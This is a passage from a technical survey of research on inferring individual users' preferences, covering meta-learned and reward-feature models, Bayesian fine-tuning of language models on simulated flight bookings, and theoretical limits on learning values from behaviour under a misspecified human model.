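| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons per training user | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

These figures were obtained with the same version of a pretrained reward model that most of the rivals used. With a newer version, Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2%, 69.6% and 69.8%. It consistently outperforms a single model for everyone, but by a small margin. Removing the meta-learning step lowered accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, the largest drop of any change tested.

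For the tenth of new PRISM users whom the system predicted worst, accuracy was 37.9%, worse than guessing. Some of this is probably due to chance. If every user had ten test comparisons and the system's true accuracy were 65% for all of them, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%. The figure is therefore not enough to conclude that the system misunderstands a particular group of people. It is more useful for comparing methods. When hard users were not given extra influence, it fell slightly, to 37.2%.

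The main experiments used only two base functions, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Doubling both of a user's weights doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking depends only on the signs and ratio of the weights. Meta-training determines this narrow family of rankings in advance, and the system can only select from it, however many choices a new user makes.

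### Reward features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same weighted sum, with more functions and no meta-learned starting point. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) independently proposed this form. The training data record which person made each choice, and a language model learns shared features φ(x, y) together with each person's weights. For a new user h, the features are frozen and the system fits only the weights in

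r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, which has no poor local solutions for training to get stuck in.

Barreto and colleagues also bound how far the average loss in training can be from the average loss over the whole population. For a given model, m raters and n choices per rater, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

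(1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(A/n + B) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ)

The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A is how much the loss varies on average between one rater's choices, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. More choices per rater reduce only the term with A.

Suppose A is 0.09, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With ten choices from each of 100 raters, the bound is 0.052. Unlimited choices from the same 100 raters lower it only to 0.042, while a single choice from each of 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.028. Wakayama and Suzuki found the same pattern for in-context learning, where longer prompts could not make up for too few training tasks. For a value learner, more data from the same raters are therefore a poor substitute for data from more raters.

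To test their model, Barreto and colleagues created artificial users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its share of adverbs. This gives 8,192 possible users. They trained on choices by 60 of them and tested on 500 others. A single model shared by all users predicted the new users' choices with 63% accuracy.

| Choices seen from the new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
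|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reward features | 55% | 57% | 59% | 71% | 77% | 79% |

The adapted model was worse than the shared one after five choices and much better after ten. When Barreto and colleagues instead fitted new weights to the shared model's features, which had been learned without distinguishing between raters, accuracy after ten choices was lower, at 63%. The outer loop had averaged away the differences that new users' weights would need to express. Networks with more flexible features also did worse, reaching at most 57% even with 100 choices, perhaps because they had too many parameters to fit.

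These users suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums of a few properties. Barreto and colleagues also used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people, holding out one at a time to serve as the new user. Reward features matched or beat the shared model in most cases, but these tests included only examples on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

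Cai and colleagues compared their method with others, including LoRe, on data from real people. Barreto and colleagues describe LoRe as having the same architecture as their own reward-feature method. For new users, LoRe was 0.8 points better than the shared model on the smaller Reddit dataset and 1.1 points worse on PRISM. Its advantage with real users was far smaller than that of reward features with artificial users, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

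### Two features that matter only together

A weighted sum assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever else the answer contains. Suppose a user likes answers that contain both a chart and a paragraph explaining it. A chart without an explanation is confusing, and an explanation without the chart is useless, so this user would rather have neither than only one. Let c be 1 if the answer has a chart and 0 otherwise, and let e be the same for the explanation. The user's score is

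3ce − c − e

The reward model has one feature for charts, c, and one for explanations, e, and scores an answer as w₁c + w₂e. Ranking an answer with neither above one with only a chart requires w₁ < 0, and ranking it above one with only an explanation requires w₂ < 0. But ranking an answer with both above one with neither requires w₁ + w₂ > 0, so no weights can produce all three rankings.

Unlimited feedback does not help. If the user compares every pair of these four kinds of answer equally often and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting weights are both about 0.39.

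| Answer contains | User's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Chart only | −1 | 0.39 |
| Explanation only | −1 | 0.39 |
| Chart and explanation | 1 | 0.79 |

The model predicts a 60% chance that the user will prefer a chart alone to an answer with neither a chart nor a paragraph explaining it, but the true probability is 27%. A million more comparisons would only bring the weights closer to 0.39. The mistake is harmless as long as the assistant can provide both, since the model correctly ranks that answer first. If the assistant cannot draw charts, however, it will still add a paragraph explaining the missing chart.

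Adding a feature equal to ce, which is 1 only when both parts are present, would solve the problem. The user's choices would then lead the model to the correct weights of −1, −1 and 3. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats a standard defence of weighted sums, that the features themselves can capture such combinations. Barreto and colleagues' features can also be complicated functions of the whole answer. But the outer loop has to learn the joint feature before the features are frozen, and it is unlikely to do so if few training users care about the combination.

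A designer can check a frozen model for this limitation. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the mixed second difference to measure how far a fitted reward departs from a sum of separate effects. In the chart example, this is the score with both features, minus the scores with each feature alone, plus the score with neither. It equals 3 for the user and 0 for any model that can only add the two features. In the paper's experiments, only the proposed hyperbolic models showed such combined effects.

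Evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) finds that wrongly assuming a weighted sum can, in the worst case, seriously distort rankings. But *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared weighted sums with models that also let pairs of features interact, using two real datasets from question-and-answer websites and one of creative writing. The weighted sums had fit scores between 0.66 and 0.77, and allowing interactions raised the scores by only 0.001 to 0.002.

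Individual effects can be large even when the average effect is small. If half of a population values a chart and its explanation only together, and the other half wants either one but not both, the two interactions can cancel out in pooled data. Training on data that records who made each choice could reveal the difference, if the raters include people from both groups.

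## How well do language models update on a user's choices?

Unlike adaptive reward models, which change a few weights to fit a new user, a chat assistant normally keeps its weights fixed during a conversation, so it has to infer what the user wants from the text so far. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this using a series of simple choices, then trained three of them to do it better.

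### Booking flights for a stranger

In the main test, an assistant helps a simulated user book flights over five rounds. Each round offers three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, and the user then says which one they wanted. After each round, the assistant also makes recommendations for 100 new sets of flights without feedback, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

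Qiu and colleagues scale each feature from 0 to 1. A user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of the four features, and the value of a flight is the weighted sum of its features, as in the reward models above. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0.5 on duration means a weak preference for long ones. The user always picks the flight with the highest value. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

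The 624 possible users are few enough for exact Bayesian inference. The "Bayesian Assistant" starts with a uniform prior over them. After each choice, it eliminates every user who would have chosen differently and recommends the flight that is best under the average weights of those who remain.

Suppose flights differed only in price and duration, which would leave 24 possible users. A user picks a flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.7 over one with price 0.8 and duration 0.2. This choice rules out 12 users, and the average weights of the rest are −0.54 for price and +0.29 for duration. The assistant now leans towards cheap flights and, more weakly, towards long ones, because its prior gives equal probability to preferring long flights and preferring short ones. If the user next pays slightly more (0.3 instead of 0.2) for a much shorter flight (0.2 instead of 0.7), only three possible users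 remain, and all of them prefer flights that are both cheap and short.

In the full task, the Bayesian Assistant reached 58% accuracy after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, stayed at 37%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best of the untuned language models, Llama 3 70B, finished at 58%, while GPT-4.1 Mini finished at 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 51%. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users finished at 47%.

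Gemma did no better with 30 rounds or with instructions to think step by step. Its recommendations were still only 38% accurate when the prompt included the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of what the user wanted, so inferring the preferences was not its only problem.

### Why guesses taught more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma and two other models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each possible user. This fine-tuning is the outer loop, and each conversation with a user is an inner loop.

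The study compared a teacher that always recommended the flight the user was about to choose with the Bayesian Assistant, a teacher whose early guesses were often wrong.

| Accuracy after one round and after five | Untuned | Tuned on right answers | Tuned on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

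The likely reason is that the right answer depends partly on facts the assistant could not yet know. Suppose 60% of the users who fit the choices so far would pick the first flight, 25% the second and 15% the third. The right answer is the first flight in 60% of such conversations, and in the rest the model learns from a target it could not have predicted from the text. The Bayesian guess depends only on the text, so the same evidence always gives the same target.

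In theory, a model could learn the same thing from enough right answers as from the Bayesian guesses. Ortega and colleagues showed that a network trained to predict an expert's action from the history learns the posterior probabilities, even though the expert knows the task. The Bayesian guesses would then just be a less noisy way to learn those probabilities from limited data. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more conversations, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

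Qiu and colleagues also tested two other explanations. One was that wrong answers helped only by keeping the model from memorizing its training data. Random errors should then help too, but Gemma tuned on right answers with 40% random errors reached only 45%. The other was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on its uniform prior, which was correct for the simulated users. To test this, they gave the teacher different priors. With a prior based on Gemma's own stated expectations about travellers, the tuned model reached 71%, and with the opposite of that prior it reached 66%. Both results are higher than the 61% from right answers, so most of the benefit came from how the teacher updated. But the wrong priors lowered accuracy by up to ten points, so the tuned model seems to have inherited part of the teacher's prior.

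### Hotels, shirts and real people

The tuned models also improved on tasks that the fine-tuning had not included. The table shows Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

| Task | Untuned | Right answers | Bayesian guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81%, exact inference |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81%, exact inference |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84%, tuned on shopping |

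The hotel task has different features but the same structure, with four features and 624 users. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses descriptions of real products. A user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL, for example, and an exact Bayesian solution would be hard to write. The advantage of Bayesian guesses was smaller there, only three points for Qwen (69% compared with 66%).

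Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose among real sets of options. Their choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time, so no method could predict them very accurately. The untuned models did well from the start but did not improve as they saw more choices. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a post about the research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain that untuned models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule is often right for real travellers. When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated users to preferences that people had stated, untuned Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%.

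The tuned models improved over the rounds, and with real people they did better than the Bayesian Assistant. The assistant's likelihood is either 0 or 1, so one choice that contradicts a user's preferences permanently rules out the correct hypothesis. If a user makes such a choice in 10% of rounds, the chance of at least one in five rounds is 41%. In simulations where users made the wrong choice between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma tuned on the assistant's guesses was also more accurate than the assistant.

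### Inside the tuned models

A model could match the Bayesian Assistant without representing anything like a belief about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for such beliefs in Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026). On held-out conversations, the version tuned on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version tuned on right answers. When the Bayesian-tuned version disagreed, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over the assistant's third. It was also overconfident, giving its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the assistant.

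Linear probes are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activations. From about layer 15 of 42, they could approximate the prior for the last round, the posterior after it, and the size of the preceding update. They worked better on the model tuned on Bayesian guesses, where the estimated prior's KL divergence from the exact answer was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the model tuned on right answers.

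Probes can recover information that a network never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues next edited the model's beliefs. They averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as one for long flights, and blended this average into the activations from other conversations. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would have. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this test.

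| Edited model | Source of the inserted belief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on Bayesian guesses | Itself | 0.77 |
| Tuned on Bayesian guesses | Model tuned on right answers | 0.61 |
| Tuned on right answers | Model tuned on Bayesian guesses | 0.61 |
| Tuned on right answers | Itself | 0.52 |

The model tuned on Bayesian guesses therefore uses its beliefs, at least in part. The swaps suggest that it has better beliefs and uses them better, since its beliefs improved the other model but did not bring it up to the same level. Tsvilodub and colleagues also applied the Bayesian Assistant's explicit rule for choosing a flight to each model's decoded beliefs. Agreement with the assistant rose only from 84% to 86% for the model tuned on Bayesian guesses, but from 69% to 78% for the other, which had apparently learned more about the user than its recommendations showed.

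The evidence falls well short of showing that the network carries out Bayes' rule step by step. Editing one position in one layer had no effect, so Tsvilodub and colleagues had to edit 8 layers across about 33 positions. They also blocked some of the model's attention to see how it combines the rounds. When the model could pass information only from one round to the next, as a running posterior would require, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When it could gather evidence from all the rounds at once, but not through intermediate recommendations, agreement fell to 68%. The model seems closer to the second procedure, but neither describes it fully. They conclude that it is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

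The results for Qwen are weaker still. Probes could recover its beliefs, but editing those beliefs had almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues had found something similar when they asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and computed recommendations from the ratings. Tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen's direct recommendations from 37% to 68%, while the accuracy of recommendations based on its ratings rose only from 34% to 36%. A model can therefore learn to recommend well without being able to report what it has learned about the user.

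### What the flight task assumes about people

The prompt includes the assumption that the user's preferences stay the same. Two other assumptions, that preferences are weighted sums and that choices accurately reflect them, appear only in the training data. Training a model to fit these conversations well favors all three assumptions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to the tuned models' agreement with the Bayesian Assistant. This is correct for these users because their preferences are fixed, so the first choice should count as much as the fifth. If a user stopped caring about price after the third round, weighting every round equally would give outdated choices too much influence, and the Bayesian Assistant might rule out every possible set of preferences.

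Because preferences are weighted sums, a flight's value can only rise or fall steadily with its departure time. No weights can describe someone who wants to leave around noon, or who minds a late departure only if there is a stopover. Every user in the fine-tuning data fits the formula, so the model gets no training in inferring preferences like these.

The tuned models did not fully learn the third assumption, since they handled inconsistent choices better than their teacher did. This may be because of their earlier training on text, or because they copied the teacher imperfectly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are highly simplified and that people's preferences may change over time.

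### Newer models and longer conversations

The untuned models in the flight test are old, and newer ones are much better at calculating probabilities from evidence laid out for them. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues gave models a list of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Separately, they asked for a decision, with a stated penalty for each kind of mistake. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made perfect decisions when there was at most one feature. They made errors as the number of features grew, mostly because they got the probabilities wrong.

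Some of these errors reflect a different inductive bias. The true rule depended only on how many features were present. When Sun and colleagues scored the same answers against a rule that also depended on which features were present, the models' losses were smaller. The prompt did not specify which kind of rule to expect.

More accurate beliefs do not always lead to better decisions. Sun and colleagues found that training models to report accurate probabilities did not necessarily improve the models' decisions. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the user's preferences, recommendations computed from its statements were 79% accurate, but those it made directly were 55% accurate.

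In a longer interaction, the model also has to keep updating correctly. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, so the same move should count as much in round 15 as in round 2. They used probes to track the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and measured how closely changes in those beliefs correlated with Bayesian updates. By round 10, the correlation had fallen below half its initial value. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

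The opponent's first and most recent moves were easiest to recover from Llama's activations, and its middle moves were hardest. Across all three models, acting on the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of games. These experiments concern opponents, not users' preferences, but a user's long series of choices poses the same statistical problem.

Models can also update too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion weights. On coin tosses, the smaller models often updated too little, while the larger ones often became too confident. In another test, the models had to work out from 50 film ratings which of four types of user had given them. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably help them predict the user's rating of another film. When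 judging disputes posted on Reddit, models also favoured a person more if they were talking to that person than if they only read the same evidence.

One remedy is to do some of the updating outside the language model. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted a user's earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew longer. Their method has the model check each hypothesis against every past answer, then discards any hypothesis that makes an answer too improbable. Together with a better way of choosing questions, this raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37 percentage points over direct prompting, and it also improved film recommendations. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model supplies only the prior, and an explicit Bayesian learner updates it on the user's choices.

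### Preferences that depend on context or change

Outside the flight task, an assistant has to decide which past choices are relevant to the current request. For *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 756 histories in which a simulated user's preference depends on the context. For example, a researcher might want a paper to emphasize classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The user reveals these preferences only through feedback in earlier conversations, and the model has to infer which one applies to a new request.

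Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten models in August 2025. On average, 49% of what it inferred about the preference was correct, and it recovered 65% of what the preference contained. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the conversations from the right context, these figures rose to 70% and 85%. The other models also improved substantially, so choosing the relevant evidence was a large part of the difficulty. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong context.

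Most of the models did best when the user's preference had changed. They tended to rely on the most recent conversations, and in these histories the new preference usually came near the end. Relying on recent conversations would fail if the latest one had been about something else.

A harder case is a user who doesn't say that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Later, she asks a question and the model has to choose among five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

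The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. The low scores are partly due to how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only those that five other models had all answered wrongly without the history, so a model that relies on its usual assumptions about people should do worse than chance. The kinds of error are more informative than the scores, because all 25 models chose the outdated preference in more than a quarter of their errors, and an even spread of errors would give exactly a quarter.

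Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so forgetting does not seem to be the main cause. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points, so they could use the new preference when it was stated but had not inferred it from the event.

However, an assistant is sometimes right to keep its old estimate of a user's preference. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large shifts in two or more of the six, and some of those shifts may reflect inconsistent ratings. An assistant that knows only that some event has occurred in a user's life should therefore usually keep its old estimate. To do better, it needs a prior over which events change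 which preferences, and it could not learn that from flight bookings by users whose preferences never change.

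## Which mistaken assumptions about values can feedback not correct?

The language models that missed a change in a user's preference did better once a sentence stated the change, so feedback can correct some mistakes about users. Other mistakes remain no matter how much feedback is given, and a few get worse with it. The outcome depends on which inherited assumption is wrong.

| Inherited error | Effect of more feedback of the same kind | Basis for this |
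|---|---|---|
| The rule gives a true value too little weight | Corrects it slowly | Proved for ideal learners; measured in reward models |
| The rule cannot represent the value | Never corrects it | Proved; how often it matters is unclear |
| The rule has the wrong human model | May correct it, or may make the rule surer of a wrong answer | Proved for simple models; measured mainly in simulations |
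| Training never taught the rule to use this kind of feedback | Little effect, or an unpredictable one | Mostly extrapolated |
| The user's values change, but training held them fixed | Corrects it late, because old choices keep their full weight | Proved for ideal learners; measured with simulated users |

The proofs concern exact Bayesian learners and similar idealized methods. They apply to a meta-learned rule only to the extent that it behaves like one of these, so applying them to a trained network is an extrapolation.

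### Too little weight, or none

A low prior probability delays learning, as the coin examples showed, but doesn't prevent it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues measured an inherited bias of this kind in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). A reward model usually starts from the weights of a language model and then learns from human comparisons, so the language model supplies something like a prior.

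One study examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. It used each reward model to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer had trained a model from each family on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

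The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings, and found the difference "surprisingly durable" as they varied the source and amount of data. One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither leaning is a mistake in itself. But the two families would have agreed if the human comparisons had fully determined the scores.

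More data cannot help if the rule has no way to represent the value, as with the user who wanted a chart and its explanation only together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes another case, a person with two values and no exchange rate between them. Someone forced to choose between a better job and living near family might choose differently on different days. A learner that assumes a single scale of value will treat this as noise and infer that the person is imperfectly rational. It might also infer that the person is indifferent and that a small pay rise would settle the choice, but it might not if the person finds the options incomparable.

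*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people hold many of their values because those values serve other values, so a learner that understands these connections can infer values that never show up in behaviour. For example, someone who saves for a child's education would presumably object to a disaster that destroyed the child's future, even if none of their choices had ever revealed this. Such inference reduces the number of values that a learner must observe directly, but it doesn't help with values that serve no others, or with a learner that cannot represent the connections.

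### Fifty choices and a wrong human model

Suppose a rule assumes that people pick what they want 90% of the time. A user wants B, but the interface highlights A, and this steers the user to A in 30 of 50 choices. In the other 20, the user picks B. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that the user wants A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each choice of B divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the rule reaches

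9³⁰ / 9²⁰ = 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to one

in favour of A. Another 50 choices with the same pattern would square this figure. A better prior would not have helped much. Even if the rule had started at a million to one in favour of B, it would have ended at about 3,500 to one in favour of A.

A rule with a better model of human choices would reach the opposite conclusion from the same data. Suppose it assumes that the interface decides 60% of choices, always in favour of A, and that users pick the option they want in 90% of the rest. A user who wants A then picks A 96% of the time, and a user who wants B picks A 64% of the time. Each choice of A now multiplies the odds for A by only 1.5, while each choice of B still divides them by 9. The 50 choices give odds of about 63 trillion to one in favour of B.

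Assuming that people are less reliable makes the error smaller but doesn't reverse it. At 60% assumed reliability instead of 90%, the rule still favours A by 58 to one. The lower assumption also hides the problem, because a 60% reliable user who wants A would pick A in 30 of 50 choices on average, exactly as observed. Under the 90% assumption, the 20 choices of B are a warning sign, since a user who wants A would pick B only about five times.

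Bayesian updating compares the available hypotheses with each other, and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that this cannot reveal what is wrong with all of them. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not easily fix this, because the learner would need to know how probable the data are if that hypothesis is true.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves that such a learner's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, given the actions it has taken. The steered user picks A 60% of the time. "Wants A" predicts 90%, a divergence of 0.31 per choice, and "wants B" predicts 10%, a divergence of 0.75. The rule therefore settles on "wants A", though neither hypothesis describes the user well.

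If steering affected only 40% of choices, the same rule would correctly settle on B. If it affected exactly half, neither hypothesis would fit better, but the rule would still tend to become confident in one of them. More than a third of the time, one option will lead by at least ten after 100 choices, which again gives odds of 3.5 billion to one or more. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) analyses this effect, which the earlier coin predictor showed with a fair coin.

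An assistant can also steer the user's choices. If it leans towards A and so lists A first, the user may pick A more often, and the assistant will count those choices as further evidence for A.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want

A designer might try to avoid this problem by having the system learn the human model and the values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

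They give three simple explanations that fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing and just acts this way.
- The person wants to perform exactly these actions, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly these actions, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Economists have a version of the second explanation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the observed choices perfectly. For the steered user, rewards of ln 0.6 for A and ln 0.4 for B reproduce the observed 60% under the Bradley–Terry formula, and they also imply that the user prefers A.

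An assistant cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any course of action under any reward function.

The usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, the three explanations above are close to the simplest possible. They prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes this length. The explanation that an agent wants R and pursues it with certain biases is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it wants the opposite of R and fails in exactly the way that produces the same behavior.

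Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is much more complicated than these three, on the grounds that human biases are detailed and people disagree about what is rational. But human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might work by combining real wants with real biases. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, which few physicists would accept. The result about reversed wants doesn't depend on the conjecture, but a single assumption, that people usually do more to get what they want than to avoid it, would rule out reversed wants.

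Experiments can help, but interpreting them also requires assumptions. A designer could highlight B instead of A and see whether the user now picks B almost every time. This would show that the highlighting matters, but it would show a preference for B only if highlighting doesn't change what the user wants, because a user who wants whatever is highlighted would make the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. This one seems safe, but it doesn't come from the observations.

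Meta-training on simulated people gives an update rule assumptions about values that feedback cannot correct. The outer loop has access to what each simulated person wants, so it can train the rule on which behaviour to treat as a mistake. Nobody has labels for what real people want, so the rule applies the simulation designer's view of mistakes to them.

In *From Observation to Intervention* (October 2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues asked whether an observer could at least detect a bias. Their simulated user tries several options, learns which ones turn out well, and chooses accordingly. A biased user sometimes misperceives the results. Suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, and the user experiences half of all failures as successes. The options then seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates would behave identically.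 An observer who sees only the choices therefore can never do better than guessing, and its odds that the user is biased never change.

In this example the bias doesn't change which option is better, so confusing the two users might do little harm. The confusion would matter if the user experienced a failure as a success more often than they experienced an actual success as one, because this would reverse the ranking.

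Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which more confident users ignore more bad results. In theory, an observer can detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user keeps choosing it, since an unbiased user would give up on it. They prove that a limited number of forced failures is enough if the user starts out sufficiently confident. The test can fail for a bias that does not depend on the user's beliefs. It also requires an assistant to deliberately cause bad results for the user, although a variant never overrides the user's choices.

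Inferring values from choices may still be possible. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering people's values from their choices in sharing games, in fine detail and with calibrated uncertainty. The method relies on a specified model of how people choose in those games, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

### How accurate must the human model be?

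No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so we need to know how much a small error matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this question for a learner with unlimited data. The most common human model, Boltzmann rationality, extends Bradley–Terry to sequences of actions. It gives an action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions.

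A learner with this model provably identifies the best actions if, in every situation, the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The steered user breaks this condition by picking A more often than B. If the learner must correctly rank every possible course of action, not only find the best, the model tolerates errors only in β. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

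Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reported that when actions are continuous, a model of human behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely to happen in practice.

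The reassurance is a bound on the average error:

E[ |θ̃ − θ*|² ] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person and the model)

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the reward parameter moves away from its best-fitting value. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. The result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

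The researchers tested the bound with simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning the task. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and had the learner infer the pad's location. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed expert flying could misplace the pad. The estimate improved as the researchers made the human model more like the players.

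This is encouraging, but the "human" was a network trained to imitate all ten players, and every model tested was a mixture of that network and a near-optimal pilot, so the experiment did not include models that were wrong in other ways.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If all rewards are tiny, a reward function and its exact opposite are numerically close, although they rank courses of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible courses of action. They prove that nearly identical behaviour can come from reward functions that are almost as different as possible by this measure. Arbitrarily small errors about how the environment works, or about how much a person discounts the future, can also lead to large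 errors in the inferred reward.

A mistaken discount factor can cause errors that feedback does not correct. With a factor of 0.90, a gain of 900 now and a loss of 1,000 at the next step cancel. With a factor of 0.91, they add up to −10. If both amounts are a million times larger, they still cancel at 0.90 but add up to −10 million at 0.91. The behaviour of a person with a factor of 0.90 therefore gives no clue to how much of this pattern their rewards contain, so a learner that assumes 0.91 could get that amount badly wrong.

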